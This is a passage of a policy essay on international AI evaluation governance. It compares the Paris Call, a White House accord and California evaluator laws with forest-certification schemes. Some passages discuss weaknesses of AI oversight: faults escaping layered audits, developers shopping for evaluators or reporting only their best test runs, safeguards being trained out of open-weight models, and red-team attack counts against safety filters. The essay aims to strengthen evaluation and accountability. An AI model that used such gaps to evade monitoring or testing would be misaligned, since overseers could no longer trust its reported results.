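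However, countries that only use AI are still customers. Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that middle-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to get the largest developers to follow the statement's guidelines. This would extend the Brussels effect to a larger group of governments. The group would have to agree on common conditions for buying or selling AI, and the statement contains none.

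France, which was absent in September, organised its own declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. Fewer governments signed than in September, but this time developers signed, and some promises are more specific. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also committed to a common evaluation framework and saw a role for the Network in making results comparable.

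Rivals are likely to accept a common format, but getting a company to report a bad result in it is harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. The two official English texts also differ on verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian text omits the word. The omission may be only an editing slip, but signatories would need verification to know whether others had kept their word.

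Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not on that list. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and planned to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Both governments seem more willing to share methods than to join a common framework.

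The governments behind these two declarations give up almost nothing except officials' time. The burden would fall on developers if they followed the texts. Anyone can refuse, and the two governments whose countries have most of the leading developers did.

### Six companies at the White House

The US government has been more successful with companies than with other countries. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

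1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevents them from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets faults repaired.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

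Each layer checks the ones before it, so the scheme could catch many faults if the layers fail for different reasons. If the internal team and the outside evaluator each miss a fifth of all faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults escape both. But suppose a tenth of faults never appear in the company's records, both teams work only from those records, and each misses a fifth of the rest. Then 13.6% escape, and a board committee that reads the teams' reports cannot lower that share. An evaluator that can run its own tests and talk to staff is much more useful than one that only audits records, but either would satisfy the accord.

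The companies chose a format that gives them a lot of discretion. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. Even so, he got signatures that the French president did not. The table compares the accord with the Paris Call's list of 9 November.

| Company | White House Accord | Paris Call |
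|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Signed | Not on the list |
| Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere | Not among the six | Signed |

Several explanations fit this pattern. The American government buys AI, controls exports of chips and can support or oppose new laws, so American companies have strong reasons to want its goodwill. The accord also leaves out the Paris Call's public repository of results. And Meta and Google may have preferred to deal with a president who says that AI companies should police themselves. Under each explanation, the government acted as a broker rather than as an example for the companies to follow. Its main contribution was to get direct competitors to make the same promise on the same day, so that none had to worry about promising first.

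In the longer term, the accord may matter most for a less conspicuous clause, in which the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings would be something like the committee in Farrell and Saloner's model, and each company could still move ahead alone, as Anthropic has done with embedded evaluators. But the accord reserves no place at the meetings for outside evaluators or the public, and a group of five developers and their main chip supplier might well agree on tests that all their models pass.

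The companies pay for the controls, and the government pays almost nothing. Any developer can decline to sign or later stop complying. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one.

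### Who should license and pay the evaluators?

California has begun by regulating evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of them. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the laws don't require developers to hire an evaluator. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers and whether to define an adequate audit.

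State law can matter abroad in two ways. First, many leading developers are based in California, so a requirement there would reach the people who build the models, not only those who sell them. Second, a foreign government that lacks the staff to judge an evaluator could accept one that California has approved. If several governments did this, one audit could satisfy them all. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the verification law, has already used an event for UN officials in New York to urge other nations and the developers to set up standards committees.

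Approval alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. This is secondhand evidence for the worry Bak-Coleman raised about AEF-1. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the danger to that in the bond ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

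A small calculation shows how much harm shopping can do, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing a serious fault, and different evaluators' mistakes are independent. A developer with a faulty model and one assigned evaluator gets a clean report 20% of the time. If it can hire *n* evaluators and publish only the best report, its chance of a clean one is

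*1 − 0.8ⁿ*

which comes to 49% with three evaluators and 67% with five. A rule that developers must disclose every evaluation they commission would remove most of this advantage. A registry would make such a rule easier to enforce, because the state would know whom to ask.

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, so that no developer pays its own. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would spread the cost to companies that now do little testing, but they could free-ride if contributions were voluntary.

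People disagree over whether the law should make audits compulsory. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would prevent companies from testing just for show. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on the developer. A careful company might do less under a compulsory audit than it would voluntarily, while a company that refuses outside auditors would have to do more. Getting more from the companies that refuse seems more important, since the least careful developer may cause the worst accident.

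Legislators would still have to decide what an auditor should look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement on the key risks and describes it as notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what assessors intend. A law could give approved evaluators the right to enter, stay long enough to finish their assessment and publish their findings, instead of prescribing a particular test.

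A right of entry would also give evaluators access without the developer's consent, which pooled funding can't do. METR already takes no fees from developers, yet it too can examine only what they agree to show it.

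## What happens when rivals back a different standard?

Rivals that dislike a leader's standard can set up their own. AI evaluation is too new for anyone to know how such competition ends, but forestry has had competing standards since the 1990s. Under forest certification, outside auditors check how an owner manages a forest, and the owner can then sell the wood with a label.

The labels grew out of a failed attempt to negotiate a treaty. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, northern governments and environmental groups wanted a binding convention on forests. Overdevest and Zeitlin recount in *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (2012) that developing countries, led by Malaysia, refused because they feared it would hold back their economies and suspected it was disguised protectionism. Austria's attempt to act alone also failed. It banned imports of tropical wood from badly managed forests,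 but withdrew the ban when exporting countries complained under world trade rules.

In 1993 environmental groups, businesses, foundations and social organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) without needing any government's consent. Its voting rules were meant to prevent a repeat of Rio. Environmental, economic and social members each hold a third of the votes, and the global north and south have equal weight within each group. Auditors visit certified forests every year and publish summaries of what they find.

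Many forest owners wanted an easier standard than the FSC's. The main American industry association set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) as a code of conduct for its own members. In Europe, associations of small landowners created a scheme now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) to resist pressure to join the FSC. The landowners reasonably complained about the cost, since a family that doesn't fell trees every year gets little from an annual audit. They also thought campaigners who knew little about growing trees dominated the FSC.

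PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its benchmarks, and it endorsed SFI in 2005. The table's figures come from FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), PEFC (2025) and PROFOR (2013), a forest policy programme hosted by the World Bank.

| Certified area | FSC | PEFC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 146 million hectares | 242 million hectares |
| 2025 | 171 million hectares | 296 million hectares |
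| Growth | 17% | 22% |

SFI forests in the United States and Canada make up almost half of PEFC's total. The environmentalists' standard has kept growing, but it covers less land than PEFC.

The two totals overlap. BM Certification's *Double certification FSC and PEFC* reports that about 95 million hectares of forest were certified under both schemes in mid-2020. The owners of these forests were multi-homing and had to follow the stricter rule wherever the two standards differed.

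### How the losing standard changed the winning one

The industry schemes began with much weaker rules. According to Overdevest and Zeitlin, the schemes lacked independent audits, consultation with people affected by logging, regular revisions, and criteria based on the condition of the forest. They began to change when buyers started comparing them with the FSC.

In the late 1990s, environmental groups organised boycotts of Home Depot, the large American hardware chain. According to *Forest Certification Programs*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, Home Depot then began to stock FSC wood and at first accepted no other label, although SFI and its parent association lobbied for theirs. The chain later commissioned an independent comparison of the two schemes, in which both took part. The consultants reported in October 2001 that the FSC put more emphasis on ecology,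 while SFI put more on industry's concerns and checked compliance more leniently.

SFI introduced third-party certification and a product label in 2002 and became fully independent of the industry association in 2007, according to *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S*. The Congressional Research Service attributes both changes largely to the comparison. The 2002 change came so soon after the comparison that SFI may already have been preparing it, perhaps because it anticipated the study's findings. The separation took six years, which allowed more time for other causes to contribute. Even so, the industry went from reporting on its own compliance with a code it had written to paying outsiders to check it.

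By 2010–11 the two American programmes looked alike in several respects.

| | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Required | Required |
| Public summary of each audit | Required | Required |
| Review of the audit by other experts | Required | Not listed |
| Exceptions to the rules | Very limited | Available |
| Full recertification | Every five years | Every three years |
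| Choice of the board | Members elect it | The current board elects new members |

SFI was stricter than the FSC about recertification, so the FSC was not the stricter program in every respect. The FSC had also changed, strengthening its process for approving auditors and making certification cheaper for small landowners by simplifying the procedures and letting them apply as a group.

Campaigners published detailed comparisons of the schemes to persuade buyers to reject the FSC's competitors. The competitors responded by copying parts of the FSC, and the FSC learned from the same reports why small forest owners preferred PEFC, though the campaigners had planned neither result.

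### Did competition make the rules stricter?

Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2003), in *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry*, concluded that each programme moved away from its original design as it tried to win support from buyers and forest owners. They thought the FSC influenced forestry through its rivals' rules as well as its own. They also saw a drawback, because the FSC was already struggling to satisfy its core members while trying to become more than a niche label. The article is one chapter of a larger comparison, *Governing through markets* (2004), which also covers British Columbia, Germany, Britain and Sweden.

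Other researchers disagreed about whether the schemes were converging, drifting apart or racing to the bottom. In *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) traced much of the disagreement to different ideas of what "strict" means. It could mean that a standard covers many subjects, imposes firm requirements on each, or sets those requirements at a demanding level. They compared the written rules of FSC's American branch and SFI on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016.

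Both schemes covered much the same subjects throughout. SFI often used language similar to the FSC's but left out the mandatory thresholds, which cost companies more. The number of firm requirements rose in both schemes, but faster in the FSC. The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of SFI's may have benefited them.

So there was no race to the bottom, but SFI did not catch up with the FSC either. This is compatible with the Home Depot story, because SFI's biggest steps towards the FSC concerned auditing and governance, which Judge-Lord and colleagues did not measure, and most of those steps came before 2008. AI developers have followed one another in a similar way, adopting the form of a safety framework more readily than the conditions for halting a release.

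The FSC also may not have caused every increase. Both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and colleagues say it is unclear whether one was reacting to the other or both were reacting to something else.

### Counting a leader's influence on a standard it opposes

Counting only the companies that follow the FSC's standard would therefore understate its effect. Suppose 100 companies own forests. A strict standard that adds 8 points of protection at each company attracts 30 of them, for a total of 240 points. A rival standard that adds 3 points attracts 60. If comparisons with the strict standard push the rival from 3 points to 5, the strict standard is responsible for another 120 points at companies that rejected it.

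The leader may deserve more credit than that. If industry created the rival standard only because the strict one existed, the leader is partly responsible for all 300 points from the rival's members. But the rival may also have drawn companies away from the strict standard. If 20 of its 60 members would otherwise have accepted the strict standard, each now provides 5 points instead of 8, for a total loss of 60. The other 40 would have accepted no standard, and they now provide 200 points.

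The history doesn't show which case applies to SFI. Judge-Lord and colleagues describe it as the industry's friendlier alternative to the FSC. *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S* reports that it began at about the same time, as an association's code for its members. Some version of the code might have existed anyway, but the industry seems less likely to have accepted outside audits without a competitor that already had them. Without the FSC, campaigners could still have boycotted Home Depot, but they could not have told it what to buy instead.

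All these points measure rules, and stricter rules are useful only if they protect forests. In its annual report, the FSC highlights a study of 70 countries from 2000 to 2021 by the economists Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko. They found that certification helped to maintain and increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. That is encouraging, but the FSC selected the study, and it is hard to separate the effect of certification from other differences between countries. PROFOR found such evaluations difficult in general, because goals such as conserving biodiversity are vague and few people are trained in both conservation science and measuring effects.

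The labels have also spread least in the tropics, even though the original campaign was about tropical deforestation. Only 13.5 million of the FSC's 171 million hectares are tropical forest, and Europe and North America account for 82% of PEFC's area. Overdevest and Zeitlin explain that most producers in developing countries could not afford certification and had few local customers who wanted it. Competition between AI standards might similarly improve the practices of careful developers without changing those of the most careless one.

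### Who could be AI's Home Depot?

The industry schemes improved because they needed the approval of buyers who could go elsewhere. Campaigners mostly targeted well-known retailers rather than logging companies. Governments added to the demand by accepting certificates as evidence when they bought wood. The US Green Building Council, which rates buildings on their environmental performance, gave credit only for FSC wood. SFI kept revising its standard to qualify, but in 2010 the council's members voted against admitting it.

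AI developers also have large customers, and the AI Safety Index already compares developers' policies much as environmental groups compared forest labels. But Home Depot gave up little by switching, because certified wood is as strong as other wood. A company that refuses to buy from a developer with weak evaluations might have to accept a worse model. Customer pressure would be strongest when several developers sell models of similar quality and weakest when one developer is far ahead, which is also when outside testing matters most. It would not work on a model that anyone can download for free, because no single buyer can keep that model off the market.

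Forest owners also gained less than they had hoped. The Congressional Research Service reports that price premiums for certified wood were small and did not always cover the cost of certification, but that owners were generally satisfied, perhaps because a label protected them from bad publicity. To get the same effect in AI, a government could give bidders for its contracts extra points for outside evaluation, as the Green Building Council did for wood. It would have to decide which evaluations qualify, and a developer whose evaluator did not qualify would either lobby to change the list or improve the evaluation, both of which SFI did.

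Without such scrutiny, having two standards makes "forum shopping" easy, meaning that people can choose whichever institution is likely to give the most convenient answer. Overdevest and Zeitlin believe that public comparison prevented this in forestry. Such comparison requires a written text from both sides. The three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index had not published full safety frameworks by mid-2026, so outsiders could not compare theirs with an American developer's. The organisation that 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai may eventually supply a text for comparison.

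### Different dangers and opposite values

Rivals may disagree about which dangers to test for, how strict to be, or who may do the testing. Disagreement about dangers is often the easiest to manage. If one government worries about hacking and another about bias, a developer can test for both.

Deshmukh (2026) argues in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* that countries need "evaluation sovereignty", the ability to design and check tests that reflect their own languages, laws and risks. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and American companies and universities produce many of the best-known ones. Her best example is India, where researchers have found that widely used models repeat stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests mostly miss. An Indian evaluator who relied on imported tests could pass a model that insults a large part of the population.

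She is less convincing about China. She notes that China wants its open models to carry Chinese perspectives and values, and infers that models will be judged by Chinese benchmarks, which would spread those values to other markets. But a developer can train a model on Chinese values without persuading anyone abroad to adopt Chinese benchmarks. Users in Africa or Latin America may choose the model because it is free, and evaluators there can still test it however they like.

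Nationality doesn't explain all the fragmentation either. Deshmukh cites a finding that 63.2% of the benchmarks companies highlight when they release models are used by only one developer. Companies often pick tests that make their models look good. Meta, for instance, drew criticism for submitting a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking, while the version it released reportedly performed worse.

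Local tests also take a lot of work to produce. The FSC tried having national groups write their own indicators for protecting forests that people have barely disturbed, with pilots in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo. The pilots produced useful results, but the FSC's secretariat now proposes a different approach because repeating the process for many landscapes in each country would take too much work. Governments that want their own AI tests could save effort by sharing the software and the grading method and writing only the questions themselves.

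Running both tests does not help when two governments want opposite results. Suppose one government's test marks a model down for repeating official propaganda, and the other's marks it down for contradicting the official position. Every answer that passes one test fails the other, so no compromise threshold would satisfy both governments. The developer could sell a different version in each country, or one government could change its standard. The governments could still share the measurement if an evaluator put the same questions to the model, published the answers, and left each government to grade them.

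If a government combines political questions and hacking tests in one evaluation, a rival can more easily dismiss the whole thing. If it published the two sets of results separately, another government that rejected its views on history could still use its findings on hacking.

### One measurement, two limits

Rivals that disagree about strictness can also share a test, provided that it is long enough for the stricter of them. Take a safeguard that should stop people from getting dangerous instructions out of a model. Regulator A will accept a failure rate below 5%, and Regulator B insists on less than 1%. If evaluators attack the safeguard *n* times and it never fails, they can rule out a true failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence once

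*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

assuming that the attacks are independent. For A, 59 attacks are enough. B needs 299. A shared test of 100 attacks with no failures would satisfy A and tell B too little.

If regulators A and B agree on the same 299 attacks and publish the number of failures, each can apply its own limit. Six failures would mean an observed rate of about 2%, which is low enough for A, even after allowing for chance, but too high for B. If the report said only "passed", the regulator that had not set the limit could not apply its own.

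The extra 240 attacks cost little if software runs them, but they could be expensive if each takes a specialist a day. B could reasonably pay for them, since only B needs them.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and sharing a common way of counting failures would not by itself make it accept European limits. It would let customers and regulators see how far Meta's limits differ from other developers', which is roughly what Home Depot's consultants did for wood.

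The stricter side is not necessarily right. Overdevest and Zeitlin criticise researchers who treat every extra prohibition on logging as an improvement without asking whether it helps a particular forest. Similarly, even a very strict threshold on an AI test achieves little if the test measures the wrong thing.

### Letting a rival's evaluators in

In the United States, two rival forestry schemes, the Forest Stewardship Council and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, both accepted outside auditors, but each required them to be approved by a different accreditation body. A forest owner could therefore submit to independent checks without trusting the rival scheme to decide which auditors were independent.

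Governments could copy this arrangement for AI. Each would approve its own evaluators, and they would agree on what a report must contain and perhaps let each other's experts inspect the methods. This would be far easier to negotiate than letting American evaluators work inside a Chinese developer, or the reverse. It would also be less reliable, because a government might approve evaluators who were lenient with its national champion.

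Rival countries can check one another's open-weight models without asking, but for closed models, as Deshmukh points out, foreign regulators mostly depend on company disclosures or third-party audits.

Open-weight developers have reason to resist standards designed for closed models. A company that runs its model on its own computers can screen what users ask, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if an evaluator finds something alarming. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this reliably, and anyone with enough skill can train the safeguards away. Such a developer could not follow a rule that depends on monitoring after release. It could follow a rule that requires testing before release, but the tests would have to be more demanding than for a closed model, since evaluators should also try removing the safeguards. Open-weight developers could fairly call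 that unequal treatment, and supporters of the rule could fairly answer that stricter testing is justified because open-weight developers, unlike closed ones, can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Secrecy is hardest to overcome in military AI. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, a commentary by the political scientist Ian Reynolds, proposes that rival states develop common benchmarks for systems that could start or escalate a war, such as AI that helps detect a nuclear attack. Reynolds points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on confidence-building measures during the Cold War although neither trusted the other. He admits that verification would be difficult, because a state may hide a system that performs badly or stay out to avoid revealing what its systems can do.

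Rivals could get part of the benefit without verification. Suppose two states agree on a test for false alarms and each runs it in private. Neither learns how the other scored, so neither is reassured. But each has a strong reason to fix a warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, and each is safer if the other fixes its own. The state that wrote the test therefore gains when its rival uses it, even if the rival never admits it. This works for preventing accidents but not for abilities that a state wants, such as hacking, because a good test would also help the rival improve its weapon.

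### Agreeing on checks before agreeing on rules

Timber-importing and timber-exporting countries could not agree on what good forestry was, so the EU asked only whether the wood was legal. Under a 2003 plan, it offered exporting countries agreements in which the two sides would work out together what the exporter's own laws required. The exporter would then track logs from forest to port, monitored by independent auditors and local citizens' groups, and issue licences for wood that complied. Ghana signed first, in 2008, and five more countries had followed by 2011.

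The EU paid for training and equipment. In 2010 it also passed a law requiring anyone who put wood on the European market to take care that it was legal, so exporters could not avoid the legality requirement by refusing an agreement. Unlike Austria's ban, the arrangement gave exporters a say in the rules that applied to them.

An AI version of the timber scheme would let each government decide which dangers its developers must test for and what limits to set. Governments would agree only on how to check that developers had run the required tests and reported the results honestly. A country could keep weak rules, but having to document them might prompt it to improve them. When the timber countries wrote down what their laws required, they found gaps and contradictions and promised to fix them.

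Overdevest and Zeitlin see this as an example of "experimentalist" governance. The parties set a broad goal, pursue it in their own ways, report their results for comparison, and then revise the goal and the methods. The approach suits situations in which nobody knows the best solution and nobody is strong enough to impose one. Krasner thought that unequal power settled the terms on which states cooperated, whereas Overdevest and Zeitlin describe what can happen when power is more evenly spread.

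AI evaluation easily meets the first condition. It meets the second between the United States and China, because neither can dictate terms to the other, but not between either of them and a small country with no frontier developer.

Their account dates from 2012, when the EU was still negotiating with several exporters, so it is better evidence about the design than about the results. Exporters also wanted to sell to Europe and receive its help. A government whose AI developers do well at home would need another reason to open those developers' records. One might be an offer from other countries to accept reports by evaluators it has approved.

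Checks can fail even when everyone has agreed to them. More than 30 years after its founding, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is still trying to keep Russian timber out of its supply chains and investigating false claims about certified wood. In 2025 its members voted to look into a digital system that would track volumes for every certificate holder. Wood can be counted at each stage, so records can show when a company sells more certified planks than it bought. An AI evaluator has no similar total to check against when a developer runs a test twenty times and reports only the best ten results.
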